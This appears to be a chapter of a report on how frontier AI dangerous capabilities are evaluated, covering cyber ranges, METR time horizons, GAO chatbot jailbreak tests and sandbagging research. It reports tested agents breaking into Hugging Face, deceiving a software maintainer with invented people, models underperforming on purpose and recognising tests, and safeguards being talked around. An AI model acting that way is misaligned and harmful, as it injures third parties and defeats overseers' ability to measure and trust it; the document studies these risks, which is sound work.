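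*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports on the hardest of these tests. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike an ordinary capture-the-flag challenge, no weakness planted for the model to find. Both models solved it in every run they completed, by finding ways through that the designers had not put there. This is much better evidence of hacking ability than a high score on exercises with known solutions. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could get from them.

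An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt. Among the three models AISI tested, the range therefore went from unsolved to apparently routine, with no partial successes in between. Ngo's complaint about pass marks applies here, because whether a model solves Zero Energy was informative for only a short time, and AISI will need a harder range to tell the next models apart.

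### Replication and self-directed action

In a hacking test, the tester gives the model its goal, but evaluators also worry about systems that could keep themselves running, acquire resources or change their own set-up without human help. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an early attempt to test for this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which reports a range of tests on the Gemini 1.0 models. Their self-proliferation tasks covered steps a system would need to take to survive on its own, such as installing a language model on a new server. Their self-reasoning tasks checked whether a model could work out that some feature of its own set-up was an obstacle, and change it. When a model failed a self-proliferation task, they could also measure how much expert help it needed to succeed, which showed how close it had come. The researchers found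 no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. AISI followed in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of tests meant to detect replication abilities as they emerge.

METR published an example protocol for autonomy more generally, covering systems that could carry out a substantial harmful task from beginning to end without humans being the bottleneck. A system counts even if it has no harmful goals of its own, because someone could steal it and direct it. The protocol leaves out models that are dangerous only because of the advice they give, so a low score would not rule out that a model could help someone make biological weapons.

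METR wanted "a continuous and 'evenly-spaced' metric" rather than a single indicator, which would have the weakness Ngo saw in pass marks. With a continuous scale, a developer can measure how the score grows with computing power, forecast when a future model will reach the danger level, and state its safety margin in the same units.

METR's scale sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and each later level covers tasks four times as long. Quick debugging problems are at level 1, harder ones at level 2, and copying the results of a machine-learning paper is at level 4. The tester works out the model's average success rate at each level and adds these rates to get a total, *L*. The model's horizon in hours is then

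*H* = 4^*L* / 60.

A model that passes everything up to an hour and fails everything longer has success rates of 1, 1 and 1, so *L* is 3 and *H* is 64 minutes. Because each level counts equally, METR can add tasks at one level without automatically raising or lowering a model's score. If METR counted the fraction of tasks solved, adding easy tasks would make every model look more capable.

Adding up the levels does lose information. METR illustrates its method with several invented models, and two of them make an instructive pair.

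| Length of task for a person | Success rate of the steady model | Success rate of the uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 97% | 70% |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 95% | 60% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 85% | 50% |
| 4 to 16 hours | 70% | 40% |
| 16 to 64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64 to 256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Horizon, *H* | 8.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

The steady model has nearly three times the horizon, and an employer would probably prefer it. But the uneven model completes a fifth of the month-long tasks, while the steady one completes none. If an attack takes a month of skilled work and the attacker can make several attempts, the model with the lower score is more dangerous. METR partly guards against this by asking testers to check that models succeed more often on easier tasks and that no score depends on a handful of tasks.

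METR acknowledged other weaknesses. The time a task takes a person is not a great measure of how hard it is for a model, or of how dangerous it would be for a model to do it. Nobody had yet shown that the scale rises smoothly with computing power. Results also varied a lot between identical runs, so if the confidence interval includes the danger threshold, METR wants testers to either repeat all the tasks until it no longer does or treat the model as over the threshold.

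The protocol sets only one limit, which METR calls very conservative. If a model's horizon is below one hour, METR thought that possessing it, releasing it or building a successor with four times the effective computing power was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. METR did not feel able to defend any mapping from higher scores to levels of danger. It suggested that developers should often respond to a worrying score by pausing and developing better tests, but acknowledged that a developer under pressure could design those tests to give the answer it wanted.

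### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure keeps human time as the unit but calculates the horizon differently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. A model then makes six independent attempts at each. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, which has roughly the form

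*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's "50% time horizon". Suppose that *h* is two hours and β is 1. The model would have an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% time horizon would be half an hour, which shows how much the headline number depends on the success rate a reader has in mind.

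A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and models usually finish much faster. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than an experienced employee would. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check.

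As models improved, METR began to run out of tasks that the models failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes this from inside METR. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, and Cotra raised her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours.

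METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 12 times the lower, a gap of more than three and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is more than a year of progress. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

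Writing longer tasks may not be enough. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can often split a month-long software project into smaller jobs. A model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the smaller jobs. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since projects benefit when everyone involved understands the whole. If it did, the time horizon would stop being a good guide to what a group of models can do at the point when knowing this mattered most.

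### The November 2026 update

METR extended its tests in November. The update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original set, and some that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of about four months for METR's time horizon plot and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used evaluations of public models to study abilities that could speed up AI research. They conclude that these abilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

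The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR has overestimated the length of every task by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time is unaffected. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. METR might, for instance, have recruited better people for its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without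 more data.

METR's plot can show fairly well how fast models are approaching a danger level of, say, 40 hours, but not whether the current model has already reached it, which is awkward for a developer that relies on thresholds.

The update also found that models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely cause is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. This works best when a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take years to recognise.

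In hacking, as in programming, it is usually clear at once whether an attempt worked. This puts hacking, a dangerous ability, among those that improve fastest. Abilities that depend on taste and judgment, which an AI system would need to run a research programme alone, may be some way behind what the time horizon suggests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger criticism. It compares horizons extrapolated from a general index of model ability with what OpenAI and Google report about AI doing real research inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap is unsurprising. METR measures newcomers doing tidy tasks, and its own follow-up work found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result and not just whether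 it passes an automatic check. Naam also used extrapolated horizons, not METR's measurements. Still, a gap this large is reason to be cautious about assuming that a model with a long horizon can do a long project in a real organisation.

METR uses other evidence besides the horizon to assess danger. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. It also concluded that the agents plausibly had the motive to do so, which no test score could have supported.

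### When models under test attacked real systems

According to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026), OpenAI said on 27 July 2026 that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, were responsible for a security incident. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with ExploitGym in an isolated environment, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models gained access to the internet. They then identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a likely source of information about the test, and broke into its systems.

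Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consulting firm's report on AI and hacking, argues that the incident was more than a demonstration of ability, because a model found previously unknown flaws and carried out a complete intrusion against a real company. That seems right, because the model succeeded against a defended network that was not built for testing. The usual doubt about cyber tests is whether success in a simplified setting would carry over to such a network.

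A score on ExploitGym would have revealed very little of this, because the test records whether a model completes its exercises. If a model had taken the answers from someone else's computers, its score would have overstated its skill at the exercises and missed a far more alarming ability. A capability score also doesn't measure what a model is willing to do to raise it. The tester set out to learn how well the models could hack, and also found that they would attack a third party without being told to.

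AISI discovered its own incident the next day, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes an evaluation meant to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI did 122 runs with seven models across the two ranges. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

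AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. The access let them download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI had also disabled the developers' cyber filters. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, noted this as the critical difference from the earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a model could do real damage. The agents in AISI's evaluation failed in their most serious attempts, but they deceived real people in pursuit of a goal without being told to, so the incident is better evidence of propensity than of capability.

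Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way, because the usual statistics require independent runs and these were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. Isolating each run from AISI's other systems could not make the runs independent while they could all reach the same websites.

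AISI cannot yet tell when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or whether they took the task for a fictional exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, but some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it thought models trained to behave well would not need this instruction.

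To find the limits of a model's ability, an evaluator sets very hard tasks, removes filters and supplies the tools an attacker would have. Each of these choices makes the result more informative, but also makes a capable model more likely to do something the evaluator did not intend. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The developers' public filters might have blocked some of the behaviour, but the test would then have measured the filters rather than the limits of the model's ability.

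### What realistic tests now cost

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Several of its teams had worked on new safeguards, with support from the NCSC. Internet access used to be the default for cyber ranges, but evaluators must now justify it for each test. AISI has also tightened its controls on what agents can reach, and it monitors evaluations while they run so that it can block an action instead of discovering it later. It has reassessed how it designs tests, on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. In August it had promised extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

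A short capture-the-flag exercise on a closed system needs few network controls and little live monitoring or security staffing, which is another reason simple tests are cheap. But many simple tests are now too easy for the strongest models, and the realistic tests that still challenge these models require all three safeguards. A government institute can pay for these safeguards more easily than a small company or university group can. The two-month pause was also a drawback, because AISI could not run its most demanding cyber tests while developers kept improving their models.

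Evaluators cannot avoid the problem by making tests less realistic, because some of the most important risks appear only in realistic settings. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, an outside evaluator's account of its own tests, describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data at a medium-sized company. Irregular and its partners had identified this as an important real-world threat. A set of questions could have tested whether the model knew the separate steps, but not whether it could connect them.

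Evaluators can instead reproduce the dangerous situation in a closed simulation. In September 2026 AISI did this with the behaviour that had surprised it in July, and found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The test put nobody outside the institute at risk, and AISI can repeat it on each new model. However, a model may notice that the setting is artificial and could behave differently than it would in a real one. In an experiment that AISI described in April, an agent inside one of its sandboxes worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff, despite measures to prevent this. A model that can do that may also be able to tell a simulated software project from a real one.

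## What does it show when a public chatbot produces an attack plan?

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan an attack in the United States. They used ordinary customer accounts and did not tell the companies. All the safeguards were on, whereas AISI switches them off to find the limits of a model's hacking ability. The safeguards on all four chatbots reacted, but each chatbot still produced information that GAO judged good enough to plan and carry out an attack.

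GAO released its findings on 18 November. Maggie Hassan, the senator who had requested them, responded that the threat to public safety was "no longer theoretical" and promised hearings in the new Congress (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). The tests are strong evidence that the safeguards on four widely used products failed, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot makes an attacker more dangerous.

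### How GAO ran and checked the tests

Hassan had asked how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and damage the economy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators consulted experts and chose one scenario for each concern: a home-made bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They took the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. GAO labelled the results A to D without revealing which product each letter stood for, and it withheld the prompts.

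*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) reports that GAO had decided to end each test once the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four tests took less than 12 hours. The investigators began with prepared prompts from published sources, which failed on every chatbot, and succeeded only after they started to improvise. A tester who scored only the prepared prompts would have given all four chatbots a perfect mark. Zach Stein-Perlman had criticised xAI's fixed list of questions for the same reason.

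The investigators then checked whether the plans were realistic. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), they consulted a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department and a director at an association of electric companies. They also looked for the suggested materials and visited suggested locations. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, says the experts confirmed that the bombs would explode and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

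Nobody built a device, and GAO could not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time. The site visits also found mistakes about the physical surroundings in two cases, but an attacker who made the same visits could have noticed and corrected them. According to Brinsa, GAO called information viable if someone could probably act on a plan based on it. This is a judgment about whether someone could attempt the attack, not whether it would succeed, which also depends on things outside any plan, such as the police and the weather.

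### What one test per chatbot can support

One success shows that something is possible, but it is almost useless for estimating how often it happens. If a chatbot's true failure rate under this kind of pressure is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in *n* tests is *p*ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a lower limit on *p*, just as the rule for no successes gives an upper limit. For one test the limit is 5%, so GAO's result for any single chatbot is compatible with a product that would fail only one such test in twenty. If we treat the four chatbots as alike and pool the tests, the limit rises to about 47%.

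Readers also cannot use the results to rank the products, even with the names restored. Each chatbot faced only one scenario, so a difference between chatbots A and C could come from the product, the scenario or luck. Random assignment stopped GAO from giving a favoured product the easier scenario, but one test per chatbot was too few to average out the effects of scenario and luck.

A more important gap concerns what the chatbots added. According to the online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, but the chatbots combined it into viable plans within hours instead of the weeks or months this would otherwise take. The claimed gain is therefore speed, which would make the ability significantly dangerous by CSIS's definition if the gain were large enough. For example, if planning an attack takes two 40-hour weeks without AI, doing it in 12 hours saves 85%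 of the time.

The summary reports no comparison group of people given the same assignment and only a search engine. The tests therefore measured the hours that planning took with a chatbot, but not the weeks or months it would supposedly take without one. GAO also cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and its investigators may have been quicker or slower than a typical attacker. A real time saving would matter most where planning is the main obstacle for attackers, because someone with a finished plan still has to obtain the materials, make them work and avoid attention.

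ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also notes Anthropic's disclosure that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. These cases show that some people seek such help, but not what the gunmen could have planned without it.

### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release, and OpenAI acknowledged that work remains. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system. It said, however, that it could not verify GAO's findings, and it objected to the comparison between models.

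Anthropic also said that it expects any single protection to fail and therefore uses several layers. GAO saw some signs of later layers. One company suspended the covert account after testing had ended, and two deleted parts of the chat history the next day, although GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors. Suspending an account could hinder someone who needs months of advice, but in these tests the investigators already had what they wanted.

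According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO in a letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate of 0.9%, in an exercise that still produced information GAO considered viable for an attack. Walsh describes a similar exchange with a company he does not name, which had reviewed the replies to more than 300 of GAO's prompts. It classed about a third as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to redirect the user to something less harmful. Walsh answered that the safeguards had still not worked, since the investigators got the information.

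The company's count and Walsh's verdict can both be right. The share of acceptable responses fairly describes how the product usually behaves. But an attacker keeps the useful responses and ignores the rest, so hundreds of refusals cannot make up for a few serious failures.

GAO was right to withhold its prompts, but without them outsiders cannot repeat the tests to check whether the products have improved. GAO could repeat the tests itself. Until it does, the public has only the companies' assurances that GAO's methods would now fail.

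### The classroom exercise of 2023

The problem of the missing comparison group dates back to at least 2023, when Emily Soice and colleagues published *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* The paper describes an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots to find out whether the chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named possible pathogens and offered guidance on several later stages. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic pathogens widely accessible as soon as scientists had credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

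Critics objected that the exercise had no control group using only the internet. The students might have found the same material in an hour with a search engine, since much of the biology in chatbots' answers comes from published text. The students also did no laboratory work, so the exercise could not show that anyone could follow the guidance. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, which did include a web-only group, found that access to the model improved performance on written tasks mildly at most.

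The exercise was still useful as an early warning. It showed that public chatbots would discuss subjects their developers wanted them to avoid, and it gave researchers a reason to run proper trials. But its conclusion about access to pathogens went far beyond what an hour of questions could support. GAO's tests are better evidence because specialists checked the output, and GAO's claim about speed is more modest. But GAO had no comparison group, so it could not measure uplift any better than the students could.

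### Repeated attacks with a published score

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, publishes results that others can compare over time. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 models. To test safeguards against biological misuse, the company makes many attempts to get past a model's protections and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. It collects new attacks through public competitions with cash prizes and keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

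The chance was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. GAO's design could easily have missed a difference like this, because each of its tests allowed many attempts and both models might well have eventually complied. Using the same measure for each new release also lets readers see whether a company's safeguards are getting stronger.

Low success rates per attempt offer less protection than they seem to. If attempts were independent, someone who made 25 of them would have a 52% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and an 80% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. This helps explain how products that refuse nearly every harmful request can all fail within 12 hours. These figures don't show that GAO's methods would work on the newer models, since Gray Swan's test covers different subjects and uses different attacks.

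Attempts are not really independent, however, and results from Gray Swan's November competition suggest that success depends heavily on who makes them. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, about 1,260 each on average, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. If each message had independently had a 2.8% chance of success, a person who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have sent very few messages, but the average rate is still a poor guide to what either a beginner or an expert could do.

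The tracker's rates measure how well the safeguards hold, so they cannot be read as a ranking of how much the models know.

### Questions that an honest chemist might ask

DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions released in October 2026, measures something closer to ability. Scale AI developed it with input from the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Sehwag (2026) explains in *Introducing DualChem* that the questions are deliberately ambiguous, so the same answer could help a graduate student with an experiment or someone with harmful aims. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them.

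The most informative result is that participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and about 48% with it, an uplift of 16 percentage points. GAO's tests lacked this kind of comparison. The result adds to the thin evidence on chemistry, and it concerns people with some training, who may be better able than complete novices to use a model's answers. Sehwag does not mention whether the participants without AI could search the web. If they could not, the gain over a realistic baseline could be smaller. The trials in biology also showed that better scores on written questions do not necessarily lead to success in a laboratory.

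DualChem also tests whether models recognise that a question could have a harmful use. They often did, but in most cases they still gave a substantive answer, and recognition was only weakly linked to refusal. Sehwag treats this as a sign that refusals alone may not be enough to manage the risk. That seems right, but answering a DualChem question is not necessarily a failure. If the person asking is a student with a failed experiment, refusing would be a mistake. Whether a model should answer depends on who is asking and why, and the question does not contain that information. Walsh makes a similar point about GAO's tests, saying that current technology cannot work out the motive behind a question.

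### Testing a product and testing a model

GAO tested public chatbots as users encounter them, each combining a model with refusal training, filters, account monitoring and often a web search tool. This was the right thing to test because Hassan wanted to know how people could misuse AI already on sale. What the model could do without those protections is a separate question.

The difference is easy to see with two invented chatbots. A tester puts 100 hazardous questions to each and checks every answer.

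| Invented chatbot | Refusals | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Correct answers possible without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95 | 5 | 0 | Between 5 and 100 |
| Ignorant | 0 | 5 | 95 | 5 |

The ignorant chatbot looks 20 times as bad as the cautious one if the tester counts every answer as a safeguard failure, but the two look equal if only correct answers count. Neither count reveals that the cautious chatbot might be far more dangerous if someone removed its refusals, because the 95 refusals don't show whether it could have answered. In GAO's tests, for example, investigators met resistance from every product but then got the information anyway, so the resistance cannot have come from inability.

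A chatbot that answers a hazardous question wrongly has still attempted something it should have declined. But safeguards exist to stop harmful help, and an answer that would mislead an attacker provides none. A correct answer that the attacker could have found in a minute provides very little. A harmful answer is therefore evidence of a dangerous ability, and of a serious failure in the safeguards, only to the extent that it is accurate and adds to what the person could already do. The plans that GAO obtained were accurate enough to satisfy its experts. They helped by saving time, but to measure how much, GAO would have needed to know how long the same work takes without a chatbot.

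## Why might a model look less capable than it is?

Refusals can hide a model's capabilities, as with the hypothetical cautious chatbot. A model may also score low because the tester set it up badly, left out a tool it needed or stopped it too early. Stronger models may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Researchers have measured the more ordinary causes in released models, but most of the evidence on deliberate underperformance comes from models that researchers trained to do it.

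### Prompts, tools and refusals

The wording of a prompt now makes little difference on simple question sets. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, an independent benchmarking group, reports that one open model's average on 198 hard science questions ranged from 74% to 80% when the prompt and the randomness of the replies were changed. With so few questions, that difference could be chance. But a prompt that works for one model can fail with another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise tests, and found that questions chosen to bring out this ability in one model could do little better than chance with another.

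Faults in the connection between the tester and the model can lower a score more than a clumsy prompt does. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models returned empty or cut-off replies. In another case, an intermediary service did not correctly pass on the setting for how hard the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on one test differed by 23 percentage points depending on which interface the tester used. Anthropic found that as many as 6% of the tasks in a programming test were failing because of errors in its own computing set-up, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Unless somebody reads the logs, these failures look like a lack of ability.

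Estimates of how much the scaffolding matters vary widely. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three kinds of scaffolding on general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain some of the gap. Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on their scaffolding, but on the harder tasks the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most from the better scaffolds.

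The effect looks smaller in programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects, Epoch AI reports differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding tools did no better than METR's default scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found gaps of at most 8 points in success rates, but one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as another for each problem solved. If a tester caps the number of tokens, the scaffold that uses more could score lower.

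The more questions a model declines, the lower it scores, so testers prefer a version without refusal training. That version may still hide capabilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training aimed only at removing open refusals could leave a model that answers badly instead of declining, and its bad answers would look like honest mistakes to the tester.

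### Too few attempts and too little computing power

The best recent measurements concern how long a tester lets the model work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how results changed when models could use more tokens on each task. One recent model's time horizon on short hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when its token limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million.

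A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time the task would take a skilled person. A model needs millions of tokens for a task that would take that person an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. In March 2026, AISI reported that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate on hacking tasks, so going from 32 million tokens to 64 million helps roughly as much as going from one million to two million.

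Small token budgets also make progress look slower than it is, since newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI had estimated, with 2.5 million tokens per task, that time horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If the earlier trend steepened by the same proportion, the doubling time would fall to about three months.

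*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the results behind AISI's account, which cover up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Letting a model submit repeated answers improved performance on every benchmark. In one version of the experiment, the model was also told whether each answer was correct. Hackers often have that kind of feedback, but someone planning a long biology experiment does not, so a score that relies on it could overstate how much a model would help with such an experiment. Larger budgets made little difference to answers in medical conversations, where every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget.

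A model can also become more capable after its tests without anyone retraining it, because outsiders may have better tools or more computing power than the developer used, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with modest elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. Falling prices have a similar effect, because ordinary users may later be able to afford what only a well-funded laboratory can afford this year. The developer of a hosted model can add safeguards in response, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

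### Underperforming on purpose

A model might sandbag, or perform below its real ability, for reasons of its own, because a dishonest developer trained it to, or because a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge only hid that knowledge. To study the problem, researchers build "password-locked" models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers can use the password to check the model's real ability, but testers would have no such check on a model that was truly sandbagging.

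Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, used such models in a game. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability. The other three were honest, though some had odd behaviours meant to confuse the investigators. A second team had 160 hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, clearing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. One of the accused was a small, ordinary model padded to look larger. The investigators expected more of it, so they found its normal mistakes suspicious.

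Further training recovered the hidden abilities much better. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in both sandbaggers, although the team ran out of time to try this on one of them during the game. But the method still classified only two of the five models correctly, because it sometimes improved honest models too, in one case by 10 percentage points. It could also overshoot, as when one sandbagger gained about 35 points from the demonstration but only 13 from its password.

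This ambiguity matters less for a safety decision than it did in the game. A developer mainly needs to know how well the model can perform. An attacker who has the weights could run the same training with little compute, and could then use the ability whether the model had been hiding it or learned it from the demonstration. The distinction still matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the model can be trusted.

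Other methods look for hidden abilities inside the model. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal activity can recover as much as further training does. Its experiments used examples of the same model performing honestly, which would be hard to get from a model that was really sandbagging. Mahran describes earlier work in which adding random noise made honest models worse but improved some that were underperforming. Taylor and colleagues tried noise after their game and thought it might have come close to the results of training, but only with great effort and with false alarms. Detectors of deception also vary from model to model and are poor at recognising kinds of deception other than those they were trained on, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head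 functional networks* (2026).

These experiments show that a tester could miss a hidden ability, but not that any released model has one. Taylor and colleagues thought that basic monitoring would probably catch sandbagging by 2025 models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that gaps in testing create uncertainty about a system without proving that it has a hidden dangerous capability.

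### Recognising a test

A model would need some way to tell tests from real use in order to underperform only on tests. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each company's family scored higher than the older ones.

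These scores measure whether models can recognise a test when asked directly, not whether they tend to do so unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The records of real use also came from public collections, and a company's private traffic may look different.

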